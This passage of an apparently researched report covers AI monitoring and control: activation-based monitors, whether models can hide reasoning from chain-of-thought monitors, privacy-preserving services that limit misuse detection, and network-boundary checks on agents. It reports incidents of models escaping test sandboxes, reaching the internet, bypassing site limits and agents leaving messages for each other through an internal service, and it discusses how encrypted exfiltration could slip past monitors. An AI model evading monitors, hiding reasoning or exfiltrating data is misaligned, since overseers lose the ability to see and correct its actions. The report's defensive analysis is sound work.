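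*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) counted such false mentions. The researchers gave the tool the difference between a model's activations before and after extra training, to test whether its descriptions would mention the subject of that training. The descriptions rarely mentioned wrong subjects, except for generic words. For one model, "book" appeared in 40% of the descriptions that should have been about something else. A description counted if any of its four samples contained the word, so a single sample would have mentioned books about 12% of the time if the samples were independent. A monitor for a rare, specific word could have far fewer false alarms than one for a common idea like "testing" or "rules", which comes up in a lot of harmless work.

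Dingeto suggests training the inspected model so that a separate probe can check selected claims. In an experiment, this raised the probe's score for ranking true claims above false ones from 0.82 to 0.96, where 0.5 is chance. However, someone has to choose the claims beforehand, which loses part of the advantage over ordinary probes.

Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic runs monitors based on these tools in production, but that the tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. The published tests seem to support this assessment. A tool that is often right about the general subject can help investigators decide where to look, and they can then check the details in other ways. It would be a poor basis for automatically banning a user or shutting down an agent.

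Activations are also less convenient as evidence after an incident. Written reasoning stays in a log, but investigators can recover activations only if someone saved them or can still run the model. Henry notes that METR could not query the main model involved in the July break-in, and that the published reports on the incident don't mention activations.

### Whether the reasoning will stay readable

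*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) argues that models have to reason in writing to do some tasks, which is partly why written reasoning is useful to monitors. A model passes information through a fixed number of layers to produce each token, which limits how many steps it can do in a row before it has to write down an intermediate result. If a harmful plan takes more steps than that, part of the plan should appear in the text.

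Early tests supported this argument. In an experiment described by METR (2025), Google DeepMind researchers had models solve hard science problems while making their reasoning appear to be about another subject. Without help, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro generally failed to fool a monitor. METR reported that Claude and GPT models struggled too.

These results are more than a year old, and newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Cheng says that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model, and that nobody knew this at its release because the benchmark didn't exist yet. The UK's AI Security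 Institute warns in its *Technical primer* (2026) that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops.

Both sides could be right for different tasks. A model that can do ten reasoning steps without writing them down can hide a decision that takes five, such as leaving a known bug in a program. Planning a break-in over several days takes far more steps, and the July agents wrote a great deal. If both sides are right, monitors will first become unable to detect short decisions, and monitoring long projects will remain useful for some time. But the number of steps a model can do without writing seems to be growing, and nobody has established how many a serious act of sabotage requires.

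Reasoning may also become unreadable without any intent to hide anything. Korbak and colleagues mention evidence that it can eventually drift away from natural language. Developers might also penalise long reasoning to save computing costs, which could have the same effect by favouring abbreviations that only the model can interpret. A monitor would then have trouble reading harmless reasoning as well.

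### What developers undertake to do

Google's stated practice is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning, and Dragan and Popa give the accidental run as an example of why. Developers who follow this practice give up an easy training signal, because they can't use the hacks they find by reading the reasoning. In return, the reasoning keeps some of its value as evidence. The accident also shows that an error in setting up the grader can cause training to penalise the reasoning unintentionally. Developers who adopt the practice need to check that their training follows it, for instance by comparing signs of hacking in the solutions with mentions of hacking in the reasoning, as Google did.

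Korbak and colleagues make the broader but less definite request that developers consider how their decisions affect monitorability. OpenAI and Anthropic have at least begun to measure these effects and publish unfavourable results, though they still released GPT-6 Astra and Claude Mythos 5.2. A firmer commitment would state in advance how much less readable a new model's reasoning is allowed to become, and which other safeguards the company must add if the model exceeds that limit.

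Companies will need the same restraint with activations. If a company used a tool's descriptions of a model's activations to decide which behaviour to penalise, training could favour activations that the tool describes as harmless. The monitor would then raise fewer alarms while becoming less reliable. An independent check would need evidence not used in training, such as a record of what the agent did.

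## AI services whose provider cannot read the conversation

Classifiers, probes and monitors of written reasoning all need the conversation in plaintext, which an AI company normally has on its own servers. Some companies are giving up part of that access because banks, hospitals and ordinary users don't want strangers to be able to read what they type. These companies lose some of their ability to detect misuse as a result, and how much they lose depends on how the service is designed.

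### The model is one of the ends

A chatbot cannot be end-to-end encrypted the way a messaging app is, because its model needs the unencrypted message to answer it. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega et al., 2024) points out that a model given only the ciphertext would get no information from it and could not give a useful answer.

An AI assistant inside an encrypted messenger needs plaintext too. When someone wants a summary of a long group chat, their phone already has the decrypted messages and can send a copy to a model elsewhere. Encryption between the group's members still works, but another party now has their messages. Knodel and colleagues compare this to showing a friend's letter to someone else, except that a company can program the app to do it without the user doing anything.

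### Computing on encrypted data

In principle, a server can calculate with numbers it can't read. Suppose a user wants a server to add 3 and 5. The user adds a secret key to each number, 10 to the first and 4 to the second, and sends 13 and 9. The server returns their sum, 22. The user subtracts both keys and gets 8, and the server has learned neither number. More elaborate schemes, known as homomorphic encryption, can both add and multiply, which is enough in theory to run a language model.

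*Mind the Trust Gap* (Biderman, Narayan and Ré, 2025) says that existing privacy techniques either make answers worse or are several orders of magnitude slower. At a thousand times slower, a ten-second answer would take almost three hours. The provider could run a safety classifier on the encrypted conversation, but the result would also be encrypted, and only the user could read it.

### A locked machine in the provider's data centre

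The practical alternative is to decrypt the conversation inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of the server that the server's owner cannot see into. The general approach is called confidential computing. Knodel and colleagues compare a TEE to a lockbox. A TEE takes an input, runs a fixed program and returns the output, and the hardware is designed to keep everyone else, including the owner, from reading or changing what happens inside.

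Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute in 2024 for requests too complex for the model on a phone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* requires that user data be accessible to nobody but the user, "not even to Apple staff, not even during active processing", and that no trace of it remain after the response. WhatsApp's Private Processing uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) for tasks such as summarising messages. Moxie Marlinspike, the founder of the encrypted messenger Signal, built a whole chatbot this way, called Confer. According to heise online's *Confer*, the chatbot's encryption keys stay on the user's device, but it still needs a TEE because the model has to run on someone else's server.

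A secure enclave is not much use if the user can't tell which program is running inside it. Remote attestation is meant to let the user check. The details vary, but it works roughly as follows.

1. The company publishes a measurement of its server software, which is a short fingerprint computed from the code. Any change to the code changes the fingerprint.
2. When the server starts, the chip measures the software it has loaded. The software creates a new pair of encryption keys and keeps the private one inside the TEE.
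3. The user's device sends the server a random number. The chip signs a statement containing that number, the measurement and the new public key. It signs with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer.
4. The device checks that the signature comes from a genuine chip and that the measurement is on the published list. If either check fails, it sends nothing.
5. The device and the TEE use the public key to agree on a shared secret. The device encrypts the prompt with it, and the TEE decrypts the prompt, runs the model and returns an encrypted answer.

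The random number prevents the company from reusing an old statement from a machine it has since altered. The signed statement must include the public key, because otherwise the company could show the user a genuine statement and then substitute its own key.

Meta's *Building Private Processing for AI tools on WhatsApp* (2025) describes checking the measurements against a ledger kept by a third party, so that users don't depend on Meta's own list. In an announcement quoted on ComputerBase, Apple likewise promises that devices will send data only to servers that prove they are running publicly listed software.

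Running a model in a trusted execution environment (TEE) slows it down far less than homomorphic encryption would. *Proof-of-Concept for Private Local-to-Cloud LLM Chat via Trusted Execution Environments* measured a slowdown of 1.87 times for standard software not adapted for a TEE. The slowdown occurs because the processor and the graphics chip have to encrypt the data they send each other.

### What the user still has to trust

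Attestation shows which program is running, but not whether that program protects users. If the published software contained a line sending every prompt to the company, the attestation would still succeed, so somebody has to read the code. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Signal's founder is building a private chatbot* says that people "with the know-how" can check what Confer's server runs. Most users therefore have to rely on those people.

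The security firm Trail of Bits reviewed WhatsApp's system and found 28 issues. Eight were of high severity and could have let attackers get around the privacy guarantees, according to *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026). Trail of Bits advises never trusting data that a program's published fingerprint doesn't cover, because a program can match its fingerprint exactly and still behave differently if it reads settings from a file outside it. The audit gave Meta the chance to fix such faults, but it also showed that a careful design by a large company can contain many. NCC Group (2025), which examined the message summaries, notes that its review had a time limit and that no such review could be exhaustive.

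Users also have to trust the chip's manufacturer, because a flaw in the hardware or a stolen signing key could make a false statement look genuine. In June 2026 Apple extended Private Cloud Compute to Google's data centres, working with the chipmaker NVIDIA. The service had previously run only in Apple's own buildings, so its users now depend on more companies.

Whether a provider can keep its promise to retain nothing also depends on what the system is used for. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024) accepts that Apple's promise may hold if the servers only answer requests. If Apple also trained models on the requests, those models' weights would retain some of the data.

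### Monitoring inside the locked machine

A company can put a classifier or a probe inside the TEE alongside the model. The monitor then has the same plaintext as in an ordinary service and can block an answer before it leaves the TEE. But the company can't read the conversations afterwards, so no person can review a flag, and the company can't search past conversations for a newly discovered attack.

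The company would also know less about its own classifier. It could let the TEE report how many answers the classifier blocked, but nobody could read those answers to see how many were harmless. It would have to measure precision on test sets, or on conversations users chose to share.

Letting the TEE report individual flags would restore some of this but reduce privacy. Under Knodel and colleagues' strict definition, nobody outside an end-to-end encrypted conversation may learn anything about its content, not even whether it contains a particular word. A flag for biological weapons reveals more than that. A chatbot that reports flags from a TEE would still be much more private than an ordinary one, but it would not be end-to-end encrypted in this sense.

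Attestation also makes it harder to keep a classifier secret. If the classifier is part of the published software, the people it is meant to catch can study it, as outsiders did with Apple's NeuralHash. If the company publishes only the classifier's fingerprint, users can tell whether it has changed but not what it flags. Independent auditors could inspect it in confidence, though users would then have to trust the auditors.

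### Models on other people's hardware

A model that runs on the user's own device doesn't need to send the conversation anywhere. Knodel and colleagues recommend this wherever possible but note that phones and laptops can run only smaller, less powerful models. The user still has to trust the maker of the device and the app. A company can ship a classifier with the model, but the person being monitored controls the classifier, which is the same weakness Apple's photo scanner had.

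With downloadable models, the developer publishes the weights and anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. The developer never sees the prompts, activations or answers, and has no account to suspend. Users can leave out any output filter it supplies, and they can retrain the model to refuse less. The developer's last chance to inspect anything is before release, and it can't recall the copies if it missed a problem in testing.

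Many people use downloadable models through a hosting company, which has the plaintext and could monitor it, although the model's developer could not. But someone who wants to avoid monitoring can run the model on their own machine. The benefit of monitoring a commercial service therefore depends partly on how much more capable its model is than the best downloadable one.

### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

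The simplest design keeps the model on the company's ordinary servers. Under a zero data retention agreement, the company promises not to keep a business customer's prompts. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also promises that OpenAI's staff cannot review the content and that the company won't train on it without permission.

The servers process plaintext, so every check that runs while the model is answering still works. However, the customer has to trust that the company deletes the data, whereas attestation would at least let someone check the software. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a buyers' guide from the consultancy Convective, stresses that the promise about "personnel" covers people, not automated systems.

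Zero retention also has exceptions. OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review, because US law requires it to report them. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, and can keep content when necessary to comply with the law or combat misuse.

The designs differ mainly in what the developer can still do once the answer has gone out.

| Design | Automated check during the answer | Human review and later investigation | Detection across many accounts |
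|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chatbot | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| TEE with attestation | Yes, inside the TEE | No | Only from flags, if the TEE reports them |
| Model on the user's device | Yes, but the user controls it | No | No |
| Downloadable model | No | No | No |
| Zero retention | Yes | Only for exceptions | Only from stored classifier results |

### Misuse spread over many requests

Anthropic's 30-day retention rule for its most capable models took effect in June 2026 and ended zero retention by default for them. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* lists best-of-N jailbreaking among the attacks the rule is meant to catch. In this attack, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt in the hope that one works. If a classifier stops 99% of the variations, at least one of 300 will get through about 95% of the time.

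A company could detect that attack without keeping any text, because hundreds of flags on one account would stand out. Attacks made up of harmless-looking requests are harder to find. Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, described someone who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

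A made-up example shows how much linking requests can help. Suppose that 1% of an ordinary user's requests and 20% of an attacker's touch on such subjects. A monitor that judges each request separately and flags all of these would catch only a fifth of the attacker's requests and wrongly flag one ordinary request in 100. If it instead flags any account with at least five such requests out of 50, it catches 98% of attackers and wrongly flags about one ordinary user in 7,000. But if an attacker divides the 50 requests equally among ten accounts that the monitor cannot link, the chance that it flags any of them is about 0.3%.

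As with OpenAI's account thresholds, the false flags would mainly affect legitimate specialists, here security researchers. The count requires only the account name and a yes or no for each request, so a company could keep it and delete the conversations. But the company would usually need the text to tell a researcher from an attacker.

By default, no Anthropic employee can read the text the company retains. If an automated system flags a conversation, a small group of approved reviewers may read it, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes unflagged conversations after 30 days unless the law requires it to keep them.

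*Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* reports that many businesses declined to use Fable 5 on these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, would not run its verified tests because doing so would have exposed its private questions. Anthropic had expected the rule to be unpopular and to put its business at risk, especially if competitors did not adopt it.

### Records that the customer keeps

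In August 2026, OpenAI announced Private Safety Processing, which looks for patterns across requests while the records stay with the customer. According to Convective, OpenAI began introducing it on 22 September. When a classifier or sampling rule selects an exchange, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and stores them in the customer's own cloud storage for 30 days. OpenAI keeps only an index. If the automated review finds a problem, OpenAI learns its category and severity but not the content of the exchange.

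Anthropic announced a similar arrangement, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, in September, and it entered public beta in November. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes automated systems that analyse a rolling window of traffic in storage the customer controls and send any flags to the customer's staff. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the alerts contain neither prompts nor responses. In the meantime, Anthropic's *Covered Models* offers eligible customers zero retention on the Fable models for a limited time.

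Both arrangements restore detection over time, at least within one customer's traffic. They help much less against an attacker who uses accounts at several companies if each customer's records stay separate.

Who receives the alert also matters. Anthropic's arrangement alerts the customer's security team, which suits cases where the customer is the victim, such as stolen credentials or an agent that breaks into an internal database. Pogorelec cites an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which an AI agent kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. If the customer is the attacker, alerting its security team achieves nothing. OpenAI's version works better in that case because OpenAI gets a signal and can act on the account.

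But OpenAI has to act without seeing the conversation. Customers who appeal can share it, but some innocent customers will be unable to because of their own duties of confidentiality. If OpenAI learned of its mistakes only through appeals, its error figures would have the same flaw as Meta's in the EU.

These arrangements are also less private than a TEE with attestation. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* argues that a company's systems can still see data its employees can't, because software has to unlock the data to scan it. When it appeared, neither company had published an independent audit. It also raises the question of whether a court could obtain logs on a customer's servers in a lawsuit against the AI company. The question is practical because, in *The New York Times*' copyright case, a court had already ordered OpenAI to preserve chats that users had deleted.

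### Studying use in aggregate

Companies can also look for patterns without having staff read individual conversations. Clio, a tool that Anthropic described in 2024, has a model summarise conversations and groups similar summaries. Analysts see a description of a group only if the group is large enough that the description is unlikely to identify anyone. This can reveal kinds of misuse that no classifier was trained to find.

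The minimum group size that protects users also hides rare events. If a group needed 100 accounts, a scheme involving five accounts would not appear unless it resembled more common activity. Aggregate analysis is therefore better at showing how people generally use a model than at finding a single careful attacker. It also needs plaintext to summarise conversations, so a provider that cannot read them could run it only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE) or on the user's device.

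### OpenAI's plan for ChatGPT

The arrangements for businesses don't cover consumer ChatGPT users, but OpenAI has said it wants to give them more privacy too. In August 2025 its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company was "very serious" about encryption but had no timeline. Axios expected it to start with temporary chats (*OpenAI weighs encryption for temporary chats*, 2025). That November, while resisting the *Times*' demand for chat logs, OpenAI put "client-side encryption for your messages with ChatGPT" on its long-term roadmap, intended to make conversations inaccessible even to OpenAI.

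The same plan includes fully automated systems to detect safety problems. Privacy Guides' *OpenAI Announces Plans for "Client-Side Encryption" for ChatGPT* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that only serious misuse and critical risks, such as threats to someone's life, may be escalated to a small, highly vetted team.

These aims are hard to combine. Encrypting on the user's device can protect stored conversations, but the model still needs plaintext to answer, so OpenAI would also need something like a TEE to prevent itself from reading that plaintext. For a reviewer to read a threat to someone's life, the software must be able to release that conversation. OpenAI could then read any conversation the classifier flagged, and a false positive would expose a private conversation to a stranger. Attestation would at least let outsiders check the conditions for release.

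### AI features inside encrypted messengers

Knodel and colleagues would allow AI features in encrypted messengers only under strict conditions. If the model can't run on the user's device, third parties must be unable to see or use the messages, or anything computed from them, without breaking the encryption. The messages may be used only to fulfil that user's request, and nobody may use them to train shared models. The features should generally be off until the user turns them on. A messenger that by default lets a third party use messages for AI should not advertise end-to-end encryption without qualification.

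These conditions rule out most safety monitoring. A flag sent to the company is computed from the messages and does not help fulfil the user's request. A classifier that blocks an answer inside the trusted execution environment (TEE) and informs only the user comes closer to meeting the conditions.

Knodel and colleagues recognise that popular messengers already depart from the strict definition. Link previews technically break it, because a third party processes the link. They also argue that encrypted apps protect people best when so many people use them that doing so attracts no attention, which gives developers a reason to include the features people expect. Meta could make the same argument for AI summaries. But a link preview exposes one web address, while a summary in a group of 20 can send 19 other people's messages to a model at one member's request. Knodel and colleagues consider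 getting consent from a whole group one of the difficult problems.

Anthropic's and OpenAI's safety teams want records that show patterns over time because their most capable models can help someone carry out a cyberattack over many sessions. The case for records is weaker for a small model that summarises family messages, which can do far less harm, so a provider gives up little safety by keeping no record of what it reads. It would be reasonable to run such a model in a TEE with no reporting, and to require records for agents that can break into computers. If a messenger replaced its summariser with one of those agents, it would need to reconsider the lack of records.

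## Checking what an AI agent does at the network boundary

An agent that runs on a company's servers has to use the company's network to send anything out. The company can inspect or limit those connections even if it can't read the content. Companies have long monitored employees' traffic this way, though they lost access to much of the content when websites began to encrypt connections.

### Four ways to handle encrypted web traffic

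Many companies route web traffic through a gateway, a machine at the edge of the network that scans for malware coming in and confidential data going out. HTTPS, the encrypted version of the web's basic protocol, prevents the gateway from reading this traffic because the browser and the website share keys that the gateway doesn't have.

One option is to intercept the traffic and decrypt it at the gateway. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma and colleagues, 2017) describes how this works.

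1. An administrator installs the company's own signing certificate on every employee's computer, so that browsers there will trust the company's signature.
2. When an employee opens a bank's website, the gateway answers in the bank's place. It presents a certificate in the bank's name, which it has just created and signed for the company.
3. The browser accepts the certificate and sets up an encrypted connection to the gateway.
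4. The gateway decrypts the traffic, inspects it and passes it to the bank over a second encrypted connection.

The company can also inspect content on the employee's computer, before the browser encrypts it. This is client-side scanning, although here the company owns the computer. A third option is to judge connections by metadata such as destination, time and volume, without decrypting them. Finally, the company can block whatever it can't inspect, but today that would cut off most of the web unless the company made many exceptions.

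All four options are available for an agent, and interception is easier to set up because the operator controls the agent's machine. However, interception removes only the connection's encryption. If the agent encrypted a file before sending it, the file will still be encrypted after the gateway decrypts the connection.

### How interception weakened connections

Durumeric and colleagues measured how common interception was and how it affected security. A browser begins each encrypted connection by listing the encryption methods it supports, and every major browser has a characteristic list. A gateway uses its own software for the second connection, so its list is usually different. If a connection is labeled as coming from Firefox but lists methods Firefox has never supported, something has intercepted it.

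The researchers applied this test to nearly eight billion connections in 2015 and 2016. They found interception in 4.0% of connections to Firefox's update servers, 6.2% of those to a group of shopping sites and 10.9% of American connections to Cloudflare, a company that delivers web pages for many sites. They then compared the security of each intercepted connection with the security the browser would have provided on its own.

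| Intercepted connections | Less secure | Severely broken | More secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox update servers | 65.7% | 36.8% | 0% |
| Shopping sites, all | 26.5% | 17.7% | 4.1% |
| Shopping sites, through a network gateway | 62.3% | 58.1% | 0.9% |
| Cloudflare | 45.3% | 16.0% | 14.0% |

"Severely broken" means an attacker on the route could have intercepted and decrypted the connection. The figures for network gateways are the most relevant to companies, because the other figures include a lot of antivirus software on home computers. Almost half of the intercepted Firefox clients matched software on Android phones.

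Durumeric and colleagues also tested twelve gateway products with their default settings. Eleven weakened security, and five of those had severe faults. Some did not properly check the website's certificate, so they could have connected an employee to an impostor. The twelfth product copied the browser's list of encryption methods.

These percentages are out of date, because the researchers tested trial versions in early 2016 and both the products and the browsers have changed since then. The underlying weakness remains, because the browser can check only its connection to the gateway. CISA's *HTTPS Interception Weakens TLS Security*, a US government alert prompted partly by the study, warns that users' computers have to rely on whatever checks the gateway makes on its connection to the server.

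An operator who intercepts an agent's traffic takes on the same risk. The gateway would handle the agent's passwords and the company's data in plaintext, which would make it an attractive target. Durumeric and colleagues thought antivirus makers should reconsider interception, since their software already runs on the computer and can read the files there. The same argument applies to agents if the operator can record what the agent does before it encrypts anything.

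### Why unreadable output is not suspicious in itself

Agents that do software work produce many files that nobody can read directly, such as compressed archives, encrypted backups and compiled programs. An operator could try to pick out the encrypted ones with a statistical test and inspect those more closely.

The usual starting point is entropy, which measures how unpredictable the bytes in a file are:

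H = −Σ p(i) × log₂ p(i)

Here p(i) is the share of bytes with value i. Entropy reaches its maximum of 8 bits per byte when all 256 possible values are equally common. English text has an entropy between 4 and 5. An encrypted file comes very close to 8, because good encryption leaves no visible pattern.

A compressed file also has close to 8 bits of entropy per byte, because compression replaces patterns with something shorter and leaves few behind. More sensitive tests can find traces of some compression methods in large files, but they are unreliable on short ones. Most archives begin with a few bytes that identify their format. These bytes are only a label, though, and even a real ZIP archive can have encrypted contents. Compiled programs are easier to recognise, but recognising one doesn't reveal what it will do.

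Even a perfect test for encryption would be of limited use. Suppose that in one month a company's agents produce 1,000 compressed archives, 20 legitimate encrypted backups and one encrypted file of stolen data. A test that mistakes 10% of the archives for encrypted files would flag 121 files, only one of them harmful. A perfect test would still flag the 20 backups along with the stolen data, so its precision would be about 5%. To find the stolen data, the operator needs to know what went into each file or where it is going.

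### An agent that makes an encrypted backup

Suppose a company has an agent back up its 200-gigabyte customer database every night. The agent is supposed to encrypt the backup with the company's key and copy it to storage the company rents from a hosting provider. But the agent might include a folder it shouldn't, use the wrong key or send a copy somewhere else.

A program that inspects only the finished file can check its name, size and creation time. Comparing the size with earlier backups takes almost no computation, and it would catch a backup that was suddenly 50% larger. But if the size of a 200-gigabyte backup normally varies by 1% from night to night, the program can't detect an extra folder smaller than about 2 gigabytes. A thousand passwords would take up roughly 20 kilobytes, a hundred-thousandth of that.

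If the program had the company's key, it could also check that each backup opens with it, which companies should do anyway. A backup that doesn't open is either damaged or encrypted with a different key, and the company should want to know in both cases. However, the program would then be reading plaintext, and there would be one more copy of the key for someone to steal.

A monitor that works before encryption has the list of files, the commands and the name of the key. It would show the extra folder immediately and could stop a command that used an unapproved key. Reading all the data would be much more expensive. At about four bytes per token, 200 gigabytes is 50 billion tokens, which would cost $50,000 a night with a language model priced at $1 per million tokens. A realistic monitor would check file names and commands but read only a sample of the contents, so it could miss confidential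 data in a file with an innocuous name.

Commands can be uninformative too. If the agent writes a program and runs it, the command may contain only the program's name, so the monitor has to work out what the program does. The monitor and its records, like transcripts of a model's reasoning, must be inaccessible to the agent.

The operator can instead restrict where the backup may go. If the network lets this job connect only to the company's storage, a copy sent anywhere else fails, whatever it contains and however the agent encrypted it. Because this rule restricts an action, a monitor that controls every connection can enforce it exactly, as Amer and colleagues proved. But the rule doesn't stop the agent from including an extra folder or using the wrong key, because the file still goes to the permitted place.

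The rule also has to identify the destination precisely. Many customers of a hosting provider may share one web address, so permitting that address could also permit access to strangers' storage. The gateway may have to decrypt the connection to tell the accounts apart, with the risks described above. The provider or the storage software may offer a way to enforce the restriction without decryption.

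| Check | Reveals | Misses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished file, without the key | Name, size and time | Contents, wrong key, small additions | Very little |
| Finished file, with the key | Contents, wrong key | Other copies of the file | Another copy of the key to protect |
| Files and commands before encryption | What the agent included and how it encrypted it | Data in unread files, effects of the agent's own programs | Computing, and access to customers' data |
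| Permitted destinations | Where the agent tries to send data and how much | Wrong contents sent to the right place | Upkeep, and failed backups when an address changes |

For this task, restricting the destination seems the best place to start, because only one destination is correct and the rule is easy to enforce. Checking the list of files would then catch most of what the restriction misses. Also checking the size of the finished file adds little.

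### Metadata and reports from users

Messaging services have more experience detecting abuse without reading content. In 2021 Riana Pfefferkorn surveyed online services and received usable answers from 13 people at 11 organisations, including WhatsApp and Wikimedia. *Content-Oblivious Trust and Safety Techniques* (Pfefferkorn, 2022) calls a method "content oblivious" if it works without the provider being able to open users' messages at will. User reports count because a user chooses to show the message to the provider.

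All 13 respondents said their services relied on user reports. Nine used automated scanning of content, and nine used metadata. Those who used metadata all looked at IP addresses (the numerical addresses of devices on the internet), account names and how often an account took actions such as sending messages. They all used it against spam and bots, but only a few used it against hate speech or self-harm.

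Pfefferkorn also asked which method was most useful for each of 12 kinds of abuse. Respondents ranked user reports first for nine, including harassment, phishing and terrorism. Scanning was far ahead for child abuse images. It tied with user reports for other sexual exploitation of children, such as grooming, and all three methods tied for spam. Metadata never ranked first alone among all respondents, but it did for bots among the nine services that also scanned content.

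The sample was small and came largely from Pfefferkorn's professional contacts, most of them at American companies. The survey collected opinions and didn't measure recall or false positives, nor did it define "most useful". The results are still good evidence that large services benefit from methods that don't require reading everything. They don't show that those methods could replace scanning for abuse images, and the respondents clearly thought they couldn't.

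User reports would work less well for chatbots than for messaging, because someone who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon has no reason to report it, unlike someone who receives a threatening message. An agent's actions are more likely to affect outsiders, who can complain if they can tell whose agent it was. For instance, a supplier who receives the wrong customer's bank details might tell the company whose agent sent them.

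Metadata is probably more useful for monitoring agents than for monitoring chatbots. The survey's respondents used it most against bots and spam, which involve large-scale automated activity, and agents can also act at that scale. Several respondents also used metadata to decide what moderators should review.

According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company used a similar arrangement to search for past incidents. A program searched about 481 million transcripts for web addresses, public IP addresses and other hints that a model had internet access. It flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%). Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others that were similar or worse.

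An earlier, narrower search missed one of the four because it did not cover a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Searching transcripts shows only indirectly whether a test was connected. A log at the network boundary would record every connection across that boundary, even if the model never wrote down an address.

### How OpenAI and Anthropic restricted access in 2026

In 2026 both companies found that their models had reached real outside systems during tests, in some cases because a misconfiguration had left a supposedly isolated test connected to the internet. In response, both cut off live internet access for some of their work.

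On 18 November OpenAI published its current rules in *Managing frontier AI risk*. The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 summarises them in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026). OpenAI considers it responsible to train its most advanced models only without internet access, because it can't yet rely on a model's good behaviour to prevent harm. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models* that the models work with a stored copy of the web instead.

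OpenAI puts three barriers between a model in training and the internet. A sandbox limits what the model may do, a virtual machine separates its work from the computer underneath, and a network boundary cuts off the whole cluster of computers. OpenAI has teams of its strongest models try to break through them. It also monitors everything its most advanced models write during research. If this monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, it alerts the security staff and stops the job automatically.

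OpenAI can also halt research jobs from a central system called Control Room, which stops a model's output within 35 seconds of an order. Control Room acts through the infrastructure that runs the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program. The delay occurs because the servers briefly store earlier permissions to run, and OpenAI is working to eliminate it. If Control Room itself fails, output from OpenAI's most advanced models stops as well.

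The 35 seconds start at the order to stop, and deciding to give that order can take much longer. On 20 September, the monitoring flagged unexpected internet access within 15 minutes and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI took two and a half hours to stop the job. An automatic stop avoids that delay but interrupts expensive training whenever the monitor is wrong. Stopping a model's output doesn't reverse what the model has already done, and may not end a program that it started on another machine.

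The restrictions loosen once OpenAI's staff start using a model for their own work, because it can then reach the internet and the company's Slack messages and source code. 日本時事新聞 reports that OpenAI calls this a major change in risk and from then on relies more on the model's training, classifiers and monitoring. The monitoring focuses on attempts to send confidential information to unauthorised destinations, much like the gateways companies use for their employees.

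Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website and working around restrictions on data. Anthropic judged the real-world impact of these actions to be minimal. It still cut live web access for its internal evaluations, according to Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026).

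Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes an action monitor that the company had already added to its tests. The monitor is a classifier that looks for models that try to escape a test environment or unexpectedly get internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The same review found several misconfigured sandboxes that models had used, though without compromising any outside system. The monitor is therefore a useful second barrier in case a sandbox has a gap that nobody has noticed.

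### What network restrictions miss and cost

A permitted destination is safe only if the agent can't use it for anything beyond its intended purpose. OpenAI's training systems needed an internal service to fetch software packages. 日本時事新聞 reports that in July, OpenAI's agents used that service to leave messages for each other and to reach the internet. A list of permitted destinations would have shown the service as approved. Operators therefore need to examine what each approved service can do and which other systems it can reach, and limit the agent to the functions it needs.

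An action can also do damage while looking harmless at the network boundary. When Claude submitted the form that Anthropic describes, a gateway that recorded only destinations and volumes would have logged a small amount of data going to an ordinary website. Submitting a form is usually part of the job for an agent that books appointments. Whether a particular form should go through depends on its content and the user's request, so the monitor needs to read both.

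Blocking all forms would prevent this kind of harm, but it would also make the agent useless for bookings. Restrictions on training and testing have less obvious drawbacks. A stored copy of the web lacks recent pages, and an agent can't use it to practise dealing with live sites that change or respond to input. Testing without live access is safer, but it may not show how a model will behave when customers connect it to the real web. Developers could reduce this problem by building realistic imitation websites, although a model may behave differently if it recognises them as a test.

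How much work an approved list creates for an ordinary operator depends on how predictable the agent's tasks are. The nightly backup needs only one destination, which rarely changes. Suppose the office assistant sends 500 emails a day and 2% of them go to addresses that aren't on the list. Someone would have to approve ten new addresses a day, which is manageable for a company. A research agent that visits 1,000 unfamiliar websites a day would generate a hundred times as many requests, and the person approving them would soon stop reading them. For that agent, the operator could allow open access to the web but keep customer data and passwords off its machine, so that it has little of value to send.
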